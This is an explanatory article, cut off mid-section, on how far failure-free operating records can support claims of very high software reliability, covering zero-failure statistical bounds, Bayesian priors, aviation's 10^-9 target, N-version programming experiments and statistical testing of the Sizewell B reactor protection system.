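# What failure-free operation can show about very high software reliability, and what survives a change to the software

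## What a period without failures can show

Software reliability is the probability that a program does its job without failing for a stated time under stated conditions of use. Engineers need a figure for it when a program controls something dangerous, such as an aircraft or a nuclear reactor, because the safety analysis of the whole system combines the failure probabilities of its parts, including the software. The most direct source of a figure is the operating record, a count of failures while the program runs in tests or in service. For critical software the relevant count is usually zero, because developers fix any defect that causes a failure and a cautious assessor restarts the count after the repair.

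If software runs for t hours without a failure, that supports a claim of about one failure in t hours, and not much better. Some requirements are far beyond what a developer could demonstrate this way before putting the system into service. For flight control, the usual figure is less than one failure in a billion hours. A failure-free record also becomes doubtful evidence once somebody changes the software or moves it to a new setting. Much of the theory comes from Bev Littlewood and his colleagues at the Centre for Software Reliability of City University, London.

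### Why software fails at random

Software fails because of faults, which are defects in its design or code, not because it wears out. A fault remains until someone removes it, and it may go unnoticed for years before a particular input triggers a failure, the event in which the running system does the wrong thing. Butler and Finelli grant in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software reliability is in one sense meaningless, because a program either meets its specification or does not.

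The chance element comes from outside the program. If a reactor's shutdown program mishandles one rare combination of pressure and temperature, it will do so every time, but nobody can say when the reactor will next produce that combination. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise says that a fault causes failures deterministically, but that their timing is uncertain because the arrival of the inputs is uncertain. He adds that even this deterministic process can look erratic in practice, since a failure may depend on what other programs in the same computer are doing.

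Faults also differ greatly in how often they cause failures. Littlewood reproduces figures that E. N. Adams published in 1984 for nine large IBM products. In each product, about a third of the faults were of the rarest kind, each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of running. About 1% or fewer were of the most troublesome kind, each causing a failure about every year and a half. A program with a thousand faults of the rarest kind would fail only about once in five years, so software can run for a long time without failing and still contain many faults.

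### Demands, hours and the operational profile

The right measure of reliability depends on how the system works. An emergency shutdown system acts only when called on. Each such occasion is a demand, and the measure is the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that the system fails on a randomly drawn demand. For a system that works continuously, such as flight control, the usual measure is the failure rate, the expected number of failures per hour. But Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observe in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that dangerous failures of flight control are most likely at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may make more sense.

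A continuously running system is also a series of separate trials. Butler and Finelli describe control programs that read their inputs and compute an answer 10 to 100 times a second. If each input has the same small chance p of causing a failure, and K inputs arrive per hour, the chance of at least one failure within t hours is 1 - (1 - p)^(Kt). This is very nearly 1 - e^(-Kpt), the formula for a constant failure rate of Kp per hour. Butler and Finelli class a requirement as ultra-high reliability if the failure rate must be below 10^-7 per hour. At ten inputs a second, K is 36,000, so that limit corresponds to a failure chance of about 2.8 × 10^-12 per input.

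Both measures depend on the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input or situation occurs in real use. If the profile changes, the same code has a different pfd, because the inputs that trigger its faults occur more or less often. Littlewood and Strigini remark that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. A tester who wants a figure for real use must therefore choose test cases at random, with the same probabilities they would have in real use. Littlewood and Strigini (1997) call this statistical testing in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, written for the European Space Agency. Testers who instead pick the cases they find most suspicious may well find more faults, but they can't turn the result into a pfd.

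### The zero-failure bound

Take a system with an unknown pfd p and let it face n demands drawn from its profile. It gets through one demand with probability 1 - p and through all n with probability (1 - p)^n. If p is large, a long clean run would be a remarkable piece of luck. The tester decides how much luck to allow for, say 1%, calls that figure a, and rejects every value of p that would make a clean run less likely than a. The largest value left standing solves

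(1 - p)^n = a

which gives p = 1 - a^(1/n), or very nearly -ln(a)/n when n is large. Since -ln(0.05) is about 3.0 and -ln(0.01) about 4.6, the bound is 3/n at a confidence level of 95% and 4.6/n at 99%.

To support a pfd of 10^-3 at 99% confidence, the system must pass n demands without failure, where 0.999^n is at most 0.01. Dividing ln(0.01) by ln(0.999) gives 4,602.9, so the system must pass 4,603 demands. Littlewood and Wright (1997) give the same number in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*.

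In continuous time, if failures occur at a constant rate r, the chance of none in t hours is e^(-rt). Setting that equal to a gives r = -ln(a)/t, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/t per hour at 95% confidence and 4.6/t at 99%.

| Failure rate to support | Failure-free hours, 95% | Failure-free hours, 99% | One copy running non-stop, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-5 per hour | 3 × 10^5 | 4.6 × 10^5 | 53 years |
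| 10^-7 per hour | 3 × 10^7 | 4.6 × 10^7 | 5,300 years |
| 10^-9 per hour | 3 × 10^9 | 4.6 × 10^9 | 530,000 years |

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same hours for rates down to 10^-8; the last row here applies the same formula. Each tenfold reduction in the rate requires ten times as many failure-free hours. Running many identical copies in the same conditions shortens the wait, but a thousand copies would still need more than 300 years to support a rate of 10^-9 with 95% confidence.

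The arithmetic assumes, among other things, that the profile is stable. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, insists that past and future inputs must have identical distributions, and gives the example of a hidden maintenance mode. Some critical software enters such a mode when it receives a special combination of inputs, and stops doing its normal job while in it. Records from ordinary service will usually not show this. If a new customer's equipment occasionally sends that combination, the program will fail every time it does, even if the old and new profiles are otherwise identical. The relevant conditions may also be hard to recognise as inputs. Ladkin describes a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

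A failure-free record can still be useful evidence when the new use differs slightly from the old. If the only difference is that one demand in a million is of an unfamiliar kind, the pfd can rise by at most 10^-6, even if the system fails on every unfamiliar demand. That increase is tolerable for a target of 10^-3, but for a target of 10^-9 it could raise the pfd to a thousand times the target, however good the record.

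The software must also stay the same throughout. Littlewood points out that a bad repair can do any amount of harm, so he would treat a repaired program as a new one and count only the operation since the last fix.

The trials must also be independent, so that once p is known, the result of one demand does not change the probability of failure on the next. Ladkin and Littlewood think many reactor protection systems come close enough to meeting this condition because they return to a fixed starting state after each demand. For a system that runs continuously, the equivalent condition is that it is memoryless. If its mean time to failure is 1,000 hours, then after an hour without failure the expected remaining time is still 1,000 hours. When trials resemble one another too closely, n trials provide less evidence than n independent ones would.

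Finally, someone has to notice every failure, including any hidden by another failure. If the checking procedure catches only half of the failures, at random, a clean record limits p/2 rather than p, so the true bound on p is twice what the formula gives.

Doubts of this sort should lower an assessor's confidence in the claim. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues make the general point that an assessor who is unsure of the assumptions cannot be as sure of the conclusion as the formula suggests. As a rough calculation, suppose an assessor would be 99% sure of the claim if the assumptions held, sees a 5% chance that one of them is false, and has no idea how the system would behave in that case. The assessor can then defend a confidence of about 94%. A longer failure-free record won't raise this above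 95% unless it also settles the doubt about the assumptions.

### Confidence and belief

A confidence level of 99% describes the test procedure. It means that a system with a pfd of 10^-3 or worse would pass the test no more than one time in a hundred. People very often misread it as a 99% chance that a system which has passed is better than 10^-3, and Ladkin and Littlewood themselves gloss it as a 99-in-100 chance that the software has the required property.

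The difference can be large. Suppose manufacturers submit a thousand systems to the test of 4,603 demands. Ten never fail, and the other 990 have a pfd of exactly 10^-3. About ten of the 990 will pass by luck, along with all ten perfect ones. About half of the accepted systems then miss the target, even though the test has the error rate that its confidence level states.

So the probability that a particular system is good depends on how probable this was before the test. Bayesian statistics makes this dependence explicit. Before seeing the record, an assessor writes down a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible values of the pfd or failure rate, and then uses the record to revise it into a posterior. A clean run shifts probability towards the lower values, which made such a run more likely. The pfd expresses uncertainty about the world, namely whether the next demand will find a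 fault. Bishop and colleagues distinguish this from the assessor's uncertainty about the pfd itself, which the posterior expresses.

Bayesian and classical calculations can give almost the same numbers. Littlewood and Wright start from a uniform prior, which treats every pfd between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean demands, the posterior probability that the pfd is below 10^-3 is 1 - 0.999^(n+1). This reaches 99% at 4,602 demands, one fewer than in the classical calculation. In continuous time, a uniform prior on the failure rate gives the same answer as the classical calculation.

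This agreement offers little reassurance because it depends on the uniform prior, which is a strange belief to hold about safety equipment. It gives even odds that the system fails on more than half of its demands. Littlewood and Wright use it to represent a lack of information, but accept that a prior based on real knowledge would be better. A more favourable prior gives a stronger conclusion, but much of that conclusion then comes from the prior, which needs evidence of its own. Littlewood and Strigini show that an assessor who gives a system an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, after testing it for only a thousand, must essentially have believed this before the test began.

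### What a count of zero leaves open

Littlewood and Wright call it dangerously misleading to enter 10^-3 in the safety analysis as a measured value after a system has passed. An assessor who is 99% sure that the pfd is below 10^-3 still holds a 1% belief that it is between 10^-3 and 1, and the bound does not indicate where in that range it might be.

A failure-free test can also be used to predict how long the system is likely to go on working. Under the uniform prior, after 4,602 demands without a failure, the chance of getting through the next m demands without one is 4,603/(4,603 + m). That chance is about 99% for 46 further demands, 82% for 1,000 and exactly one half for 4,603, so a test of thousands of demands supports near-certainty about only a few dozen more. Littlewood and Strigini find the same pattern in hours of operation. Starting from a prior that represents ignorance, t hours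 without failure give an even chance of another t hours without failure.

The bound can just as easily make the software seem less reliable than it is. It is the worst value that the record does not rule out, and a count of zero gives no reason to think that the true value is close to it. Even under the uniform prior, the posterior mean is about one failure in 4,600 demands, less than a quarter of the bound.

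The test also does not separate good systems from very good ones. A system with a pfd of 5 × 10^-4 has about a 10% chance of passing 4,603 demands. At 10^-4 the chance is 63% and at 10^-5 it is 95%, while a system with no faults always passes. The 10^-5 system and the fault-free system would therefore nearly always produce identical records. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that a development team might meet one of the most demanding reliability targets, but nobody would know until the product had been in use for a very long time.

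## Flight control software required to fail less than once in a billion hours

### Where the figure comes from

In civil aviation, the target of one failure in a billion hours comes from a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requirement that failures of an airliner's critical systems be "extremely improbable". In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson cite the FAA's definition of such a failure as one that is not expected within the total life of a model's whole fleet. They report that, in practice, engineers took this to mean no more than 10^-9 failures per hour, or per event for an activity such as landing.

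The requirement is reasonable for a fleet, even though a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that a critical system with this failure rate has about a 0.1 chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. That implies about 10^8 flying hours, or roughly nine hours a day for each aircraft. An airliner has many critical systems, and ten that each just met the target would together cause an average of one catastrophic failure over the fleet's lifetime. A single system with a rate of 10^-7 per hour would cause about ten.

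Suppose the fleet flies all its 10^8 hours without a failure of the system. The zero-failure bound then shows, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 3 × 10^-8 per hour, which is thirty times the target. Even the fleet's whole service life would be too short to confirm the requirement, and the authorities have to decide before the first passenger flight.

Other systems have had similar requirements. Littlewood and Strigini also mention a computer for urban trains that had to fail less than once in 10^12 hours, and an American air traffic control system that could be out of service for only three seconds a year.

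### What a thousand hours can add to an assessor's belief

Littlewood and Strigini take a Bayesian approach. They assume that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate r, and they describe the assessor's prior for r with a gamma distribution. This distribution has two adjustable positive parameters, a and b, a density proportional to r^(a-1) e^(-br), and a mean of a/b. It roughly represents the beliefs of someone who has already seen a failures in b hours.

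Multiplying the prior by e^(-r t0), the chance of a clean run of t0 hours, gives a density proportional to r^(a-1) e^(-(b + t0)r). That is another gamma distribution, with b + t0 in place of b. To predict the future, the assessor takes the chance of surviving a further t hours at a given rate, e^(-rt), and averages it over the posterior. The result is

P(no failure in the next t hours) = ((b + t0)/(b + t0 + t))^a

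An assessor who knows nothing about the rate would want a and b as small as possible, so that the data dominate. If the record contains at least one failure, both can shrink to zero. If it contains none, the posterior then has infinite total weight and yields no usable probabilities. Littlewood and Strigini therefore use a uniform prior, with a = 1 and b = 0. The formula becomes

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t0/(t0 + t)

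When t equals t0, the chance of surviving a further t0 hours is one half. This assessor therefore needs 10^9 hours of failure-free operation to conclude that the median time to failure is 10^9 hours. After a test of 1,000 hours, the chance of surviving a million more is 1,000/1,001,000, or about one in a thousand.

The first formula also shows how much a favourable prior contributes to a stronger conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini consider an assessor who wants to believe, after only 10^3 hours of testing, that the median time to failure is 10^6 hours. The formula must then equal one half, which restricts the choice of a and b. One pair that works is a = 0.11 and b = 837.2, but an assessor with this prior already saw a 45.8% chance of a million failure-free hours before the test began. With another pair, a = 0.5 and b = 332,333, the chance before the test was 49.9%. The test raises both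 figures to 50%.

This result does not depend on the gamma distribution. For any prior, the chance that a system that has lasted 1,000 hours will last a million more is the prior chance of lasting 1,001,000 hours divided by the prior chance of lasting 1,000. If the assessor was nearly sure that the system would pass the 1,000-hour test, the divisor is close to one. For the quotient to be one half, the prior chance of lasting 1,001,000 hours must already have been close to one half.

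An assessor can start from a much lower figure only if they expected the software to fail in the test. With b = 1 and a just above 0.1, for instance, the prior chance of a million failure-free hours is about 25%, but the same prior gives about a 50% chance of a failure within the first 1,000 hours. That would be a strange opinion of flight control software that a manufacturer has submitted for approval.

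The choice of "ignorance" prior is open to dispute, and Littlewood and Strigini call theirs rather unrealistic. Another common choice weights each failure rate r by 1/√r, which corresponds to a = 0.5 and b = 0. The median time to failure is then three times the length of the test instead of equal to it. The difference hardly matters when the target is a million times the length of the test.

Reducing a to 0.1 has a much larger effect, and makes the median about 1,000 times the length of the test. But this prior already gives substantial weight to very low failure rates. A quarter of the weight it gives to rates below 10^-3 per hour lies below 10^-9, compared with one millionth under the uniform prior. The improvement comes from what the assessor believed before the test, which a thousand hours of testing can do little to confirm.

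An assessor could reasonably start out confident in the software if there were evidence to support that confidence, most naturally the developer's track record. Littlewood and Strigini treat each earlier product as a trial that either met its ultra-high reliability target or did not. If the assessor starts with no view of the success rate, n successes in n projects give a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next project will also succeed. Ten successes give 92%, and reaching 99.9% would take 998.

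Even this is optimistic, because someone would first have to establish that each earlier product met its target, which is the original problem again. The projects must also be similar, and nobody has a measure of similarity for software. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building a fly-by-wire system, in which computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. They expect an assessor who combines a good track record with a long failure-free test to be more confident than either would justify alone, but not dramatically so.

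### Testing many copies, or testing quickly

Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, reach a similar conclusion with classical statistics. They consider life testing, in which testers run copies of a system until some fail. Their target is a failure probability of 10^-9 for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than 10^-9 per hour. A system that just meets it has a mean time to failure of 10^10 hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would still take 114 years on average. They add that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

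Stopping at the first failure is also a poor test. If testers allow a 5% risk of rejecting a system that just meets the target, they have a more than 50% chance of accepting one that fails ten times as often. To cut that chance to about 1%, they must wait for three failures, which would take 342 years on average with 10,000 copies.

Slow systems are an exception. The number of tests needed depends on how many inputs the software handles in ten hours of service, so a program that receives few inputs needs fewer tests. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected times to a first failure for a system that just meets the target are as follows.

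| Inputs in service | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per second | 114,000 years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

This does not help with flight control, which receives about ten or more inputs a second. Butler and Finelli also think the table is too optimistic about slow systems, because a program that receives inputs less often usually does more work on each one, and testers need time to check the answers.

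Faster computers have since changed these calculations. At ten inputs a second, the target corresponds to one failure in about 3.6 × 10^14 inputs. If an emulator, a program that imitates the flight computer, could process an input every microsecond, a thousand processors would get through that many in about four days. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), reviewing their own article in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that cheap computing has made very extensive simulated testing feasible. They warn that other doubts then matter more, such as whether testers can trust the test equipment and the oracle, the means of deciding whether an answer is correct. The simulated flights must also follow the operational profile of real ones, because with a target of 10^-9, omitting even a very rare situation could matter.

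### Extrapolating from repairs

The tests described so far leave the software unchanged. During development, programmers repair it after each failure, and failures usually become rarer. A reliability growth model extrapolates the trend in the times between failures to estimate the program's current reliability. Littlewood and Strigini think these models can give accurate estimates for modest reliability targets, if the test inputs are representative and analysts first check how well each model has predicted the same program's earlier failures.

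Littlewood and Strigini's example is a command and control system under test. After the 40th failure, at 6,380 units of running time, the model's estimate of the mean time to the next failure was 289 units. After the 130th, at 74,364 units, the estimate was 1,054. Test time had grown almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to failure had grown less than fourfold. Littlewood and Strigini saw these diminishing returns consistently in their work. They occur because programmers find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures first. Each remaining fault takes longer to find, and removing it improves reliability less.

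Butler and Finelli extrapolated such a trend to the aviation target, using data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan on six programs. In the program labelled A1, the probability of failure per input was 0.98 after one repair and 0.00077 after six. A straight line through the logarithms of the values implies that each repair divides the probability by about four. At ten inputs a second, the target is 2.78 × 10^-15 per input, which the line reaches after 23 repairs. But the 23rd fault causes a failure only about once in 10^14 inputs, so testers would wait 340,000 years on average to see it. For the other programs, the wait for the last fault ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

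Butler and Finelli also tried an easier case, in which the software receives one input a minute in service and tests run a thousand times faster than real time. Program A1 then needs only 17 repairs, but the last fault still takes 42 years to appear.

These estimates depend on a line fitted to six points and extended over another eleven powers of ten. Butler and Finelli accept this extrapolation only for the sake of argument, and it may be too optimistic for A1, since the last three repairs each reduced the failure probability by a factor of only about 1.5. Even a perfect model would not remove the wait, because testers who find faults by watching for failures cannot repair a fault before it causes a failure.

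### Voting between separately written versions

Hardware engineers build very reliable systems from less reliable parts by using several of them at once. N-version programming applies this idea to software. Separate teams write several versions of a program from one specification, all versions run on the same inputs, and the system acts on the majority answer. A fault in one version does no harm unless another version fails at the same moment.

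Butler and Finelli calculate what this would achieve if the versions failed independently. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, the probability that at least two fail on the same input, and so defeat the vote, is about 3 × (10^-6)^2, or 3 × 10^-12. At one input a second, the chance of a system failure within an hour is about 10^-8. About five weeks of failure-free running would support the one-in-a-million figure for each version at 95% confidence. With independence, three modest test results would therefore be enough to support an ultra-high reliability claim. Without it, the chance of failure within an hour could be anything from zero to about 1%.

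The assumption that the versions fail independently also needs evidence, and testing is a poor way to get it. The system fails whenever two of the three versions fail together, so the probability of each joint failure must be below the target for the whole system. Measuring that probability directly is as hard as measuring the whole system's reliability.

A test without joint failures can also wrongly suggest that versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail at a rate of 10^-5 per hour, so joint failures would occur at 10^-10 per hour if the versions were independent. If the true joint failure rate were 10^-7 per hour, a test lasting 100 years would still have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Anyone who took that result as proof of independence would claim that the system was hundreds of times more reliable than it is.

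In the best-known experiment on the question, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Before entering the experiment, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that the tests would not filter out shared faults. All 27 programs then ran on the same million random inputs. A program failed on an input if it crashed or any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program.

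Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the average was about 700 failures per million inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, gives 127 as the expected number of inputs with at least two failures if the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, with the observed count about 100 standard deviations above the expected count.

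About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson did not think any of the shared faults came from an unclear specification.

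Versions can fail together even if no two programmers make the same mistake. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are harder than others, so one version's failure suggests that the input is hard and that a second version is more likely to fail on it too. Suppose one input in a thousand is hard, and each version fails on a tenth of the hard inputs, chosen independently, and on no others. Each version then fails once in 10,000 inputs. Multiplying the two failure rates gives one joint failure in 100 million inputs, but the true figure is one in 100,000.

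The experiment started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who helped originate N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson had used a casual process, student programmers, a small problem and too little testing. They thought a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They cited a UCLA experiment with six versions in six programming languages, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

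Knight and Leveson replied that a vote depends on whether versions fail on the same input, not on whether their faults look alike. They found no evidence that the UCLA group had tested for independent failures. Their own programs also failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. As for the size of the problem, the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages partly because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the teams less room to differ. Meanwhile, a NASA-led project in which one of the critics took part had studied 20 versions from four universities and also rejected the assumption that versions fail independently.

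Knight and Leveson have the better argument on independence, since their critics offered no statistical test with the opposite result. The objection about scale is more convincing, because programs of at most about a thousand lines, written by students, cannot show how large professional projects would behave. Knight and Leveson had already said in the original paper that the result might not extend to other programs.

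Voting is still useful. In the 1986 data, the average failure rate fell about seventeen-fold, from 0.0007 for single programs to 0.00004 for groups of three. If the programs had failed independently, with the same individual failure counts, the rate for groups of three would have been about one in a million, more than thirty times lower still.

Researchers have found the same pattern in software written by AI. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs from AI coding agents, which write and correct software with little human help. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs in a million, when 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Voting still reduced the mean number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed.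 In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs from twelve language models on 224 problems. Voting among three versions gave only 43% of the improvement expected if the versions failed independently, and less than 30% when all the versions came from the same model.

If a group of program versions never fails on a million random inputs, that supports only the claim that its failure probability is below about three in a million per input. Butler and Finelli saw this as a limit on all such experiments. To observe joint failures, researchers must study systems far less reliable than flight control software has to be. Their results can disprove independence between versions at that level of reliability, but cannot establish it at a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour.

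### Certification without a number

The aviation industry responded by setting no numerical target for software. Its main guidance on airborne software is DO-178, published jointly by the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE. Littlewood and Strigini quote a passage from the 1985 edition and a 1992 draft of the next. The committee had looked at ways to estimate the probability of errors remaining after verification, so that it could set numerical requirements. It concluded that no available method gave results it could trust to the level required, so the document gave guidance on good practice and documentation instead. DO-178C, the 2011 edition, also gives no guidance on predicting software reliability.

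In Littlewood and Strigini's blunt interpretation, the authorities require a very low failure probability, know that nobody can prove it, and certify the software by some other, insufficient method. The 10^-9 requirement, as they cite it, excludes software faults. They object that a figure derived from an analysis of the risk to the aircraft would have to cover failures from every cause, including design faults.

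The authorities' position is defensible if the software also prevents accidents. Littlewood and Strigini note that fly-by-wire controls can protect against some pilot errors, so an aircraft might be safer with software of unproven reliability than without it. They accept that such benefits may justify a system, but want the comparison to assume only the fairly low reliability that evidence can support.

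In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini judged that their basic message still held. By then, some engineers they respected opposed any use of probabilities for design faults, seeing it as a waste of effort and an invitation to self-deception. Others used arguments like Littlewood and Strigini's to defend DO-178B, the edition then in use, saying that nobody could demonstrate 10^-9 anyway. Littlewood and Strigini answered that the two groups could settle their differences only by asking which practices make accidents less frequent, which is a question about probabilities.

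They also denied having set a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, although other writers often credited them with one of 10^-4 or 10^-5 per demand. In their view, the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the money for testing, and it moves as technology changes. A protection system of a few lines of code differs greatly from a national air traffic control network.

They were disappointed that the industry had learned so little from twenty years of experience. For example, nobody was collecting figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" of a program later turned out to be false. If they rewrote the article, they would give more attention to how confident an assessor can be in a claim. They had also come to see good development practice as evidence that software might contain no faults, rather than as evidence for a particular failure rate.

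## A reactor protection system tested on thousands of demands

A nuclear reactor has a protection system that shuts it down after a fault, such as a loss of coolant or a pump failure. Real demands on the system are rare, but testers can simulate one, check the response, reset the system and start the next straight away. If real demands came once a year, 4,603 simulated ones would represent 4,603 years of service but take just over three days at one a minute. The required reliability is also far lower than for flight control. For the protection software at Sizewell B, a reactor on the east coast of England, the final requirement was a pfd of 10^-3, which 4,603 demands without a failure can support at 99% confidence.

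### The two protection systems at Sizewell B

Sizewell B has a primary protection system that runs on software and a secondary one that uses simpler hardware. Either can shut down the reactor on its own. The UK government told Parliament that the primary system protects against all faults and the secondary against the more likely ones (Hansard, 1989).

Before the reactor opened, The Independent reported that the British Computer Society had objected to the software in an open letter to the nuclear inspectorate. The society called it unsatisfactory to depend on every item in a program of 100,000 lines and wanted the builder, Nuclear Electric, to upgrade the secondary system.

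The primary system originally needed a pfd no worse than 10^-4. According to Bishop and colleagues, experts in the nuclear industry could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. The evidence included tests, static analysis (examining the code without running it), and the quality of the development process. A review of the whole plant's safety case then found that 10^-3 was enough for the primary system, partly because the secondary system could support a stronger claim than before.

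If the primary system has a pfd of 10^-3, the secondary has one of 10^-4, and they fail independently, then both fail on the same demand with probability 10^-7. No feasible test could confirm that figure directly, since it would take about 46 million failure-free demands at 99% confidence. The multiplication applies only to faults that both systems cover. If only the primary system covers a fault, the combined risk is that low only when the fault itself is rare. For example, if such a fault occurs once in 10,000 years, a primary system with a pfd of 10^-3 would fail to respond to it about once in ten million years.

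The regulators accepted the revised figure because of the development process and the static analysis. After they had licensed the reactor, testers ran extensive statistical tests on the software, which supported 10^-3 with high confidence. Bishop and colleagues do not say how many demands the testers ran, but even 95% confidence in that figure requires at least 2,995.

### Simulating a demand

A demand on a protection system is a sequence of changing temperatures, pressures and flows. Testers can generate one by choosing a type of fault at random, weighted by how often each type occurs, and then choosing its severity and the state of the reactor when it begins. A computer model of the plant calculates the signals the sensors would produce, and a test harness feeds them to the protection system and records whether the system orders a shutdown.

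The Sizewell B project was already using some of this equipment before the statistical tests. Tooley and Stokes (1992), in *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]*, describe a test programme on a representative set of the primary system's equipment, with a harness from Rolls-Royce and Associates. For the later statistical tests, Littlewood cites May, Hughes and Lunn (1995), in *Reliability estimation from appropriate testing of plant protection software*. They stress that the plant model's signals must follow the operational profile as well as being signals that the real plant could have produced.

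Constructing the tests is harder than the statistics. A University of Bristol case study for REF 2021, a national assessment of research at British universities, identifies the two main research problems as simulating the random course of reactor accidents and defining tests so that testers could sample them at random. *Case Studies in Operation Profile Based Statistical Testing* (Walker, 2024) describes an EDF Energy project that showed a pfd below 10^-2 with high confidence. At 99% confidence, that takes only 459 failure-free demands, but the testing cost £50,000 to £70,000. Specifying the tests took three to six months, and running and analysing them took about six more. Covid restrictions stretched the project to about two years. Automation can reduce the work of running the tests. In a project for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, an automated platform supplied the signals for each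 test and checked for the shutdown signal.

Random sampling can also miss very rare faults. If one demand in 10,000 comes from a particular kind of fault, there is a 63% chance that 4,603 random demands include no example of it. The system could then pass even if it mishandled that fault every time, and its overall pfd could still be better than 10^-3. This matters for a plant like Sizewell B, where the secondary system does not cover the less likely faults. To estimate the pfd for one of those faults, testers have to sample demands of that kind separately.

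### The UK limit of 10^-4

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) considers 10^-4 the best pfd that current techniques allow a plant's operator to justifiably claim for any single computer-based safety system. ONR states this limit in its guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), and accepts that advances in software engineering could one day justify a lower figure. The 2023 edition made no technical changes to the previous one, and ONR has scheduled the next major review for December 2026.

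The limit applies only to systems with the strongest evidence. Without a robust justification, ONR expects operators to claim a pfd of no better than about 0.3. To claim more, an operator must show that the developers followed good practice throughout and that independent specialists then examined the finished product. ONR highly recommends statistical testing to support the number, but wants the case for the software to rest mainly on engineering standards and analysis. For systems in the middle of its three safety classes, operators can normally claim a pfd of 10^-2, and 10^-3 at best.

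ONR bases the 10^-4 limit on a wider judgement than the number of tests needed, including the complexity of the systems. It gives about 46,000 failure-free tests as the requirement for 10^-4 at 99% confidence, which would take 32 days at one test a minute. Ten times as many, enough for 10^-5, would take less than a year. ONR also lists conditions that more testing does not help to meet, such as a realistic operational profile and a test configuration that matches the one in service. A mistake in the plant model, for example, would affect every test.

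The plans for a later British reactor design, the UK EPR, show the same difference in scale. EDF and AREVA proposed 5,000 tests on the protection equipment itself, and possibly 50,000 on a simulator as research. If no test failed, the equipment tests would support a probability of failure on demand of about 9.2 × 10^-4 at 99% confidence, and the simulator tests about 9.2 × 10^-5. Only the simulator tests would be numerous enough to support a claim of 10^-4, and their result would also depend on how closely the simulator matched the equipment. ONR asked the companies to define the number of tests more fully.

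If a plant needs a pfd below 10^-4, ONR expects a simple hardware-based backup, as at Sizewell B. Despite significant research, ONR considers it an open question whether anyone can show that two complex computer-based systems are independent enough to justify multiplying their pfds. Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which students' programs failed together, gives some reason for this caution. ONR does not rule out using two computer-based systems, but it wants a case-by-case analysis that includes an independent assessment of everything that could make both fail at once.

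Bishop and colleagues complain that in the Sizewell B discussions nobody could say how confident the assessors were in 10^-3, or how confident the regulator needed to be. ONR now expects failure probabilities at a confidence level of 95% to 99%, unless it specifies otherwise.

It makes an exception for the analysis that combines the risks of the whole plant, where operators may use a best estimate at 50% confidence. Supporting a pfd of 10^-4 at that confidence takes only about 7,000 failure-free tests. Under a uniform prior, the assessor's probability that the next demand fails would be higher after those tests, at about 1.4 × 10^-4, because it is an average that reflects the small chance that the pfd is much higher than 10^-4.

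### A worst case from one stated belief

During the Sizewell B discussions, Bishop and colleagues noticed an informal argument, roughly that if we are reasonably confident the pfd is below 10^-4, we can be cautious by claiming only 10^-3 and treating that as the true value in the plant's safety analysis. They investigated when this reasoning is sound, which led to an early form of conservative Bayesian inference (CBI).

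The number that the plant analysis needs is the probability that the system fails on a randomly drawn demand. For an assessor who is unsure of the pfd, this is the mean of their probability distribution for it. But experts find it very hard to supply a whole distribution. Bishop and colleagues therefore ask for only one statement, a claimed value y and a doubt a:

P(pfd at most y) = 1 - a

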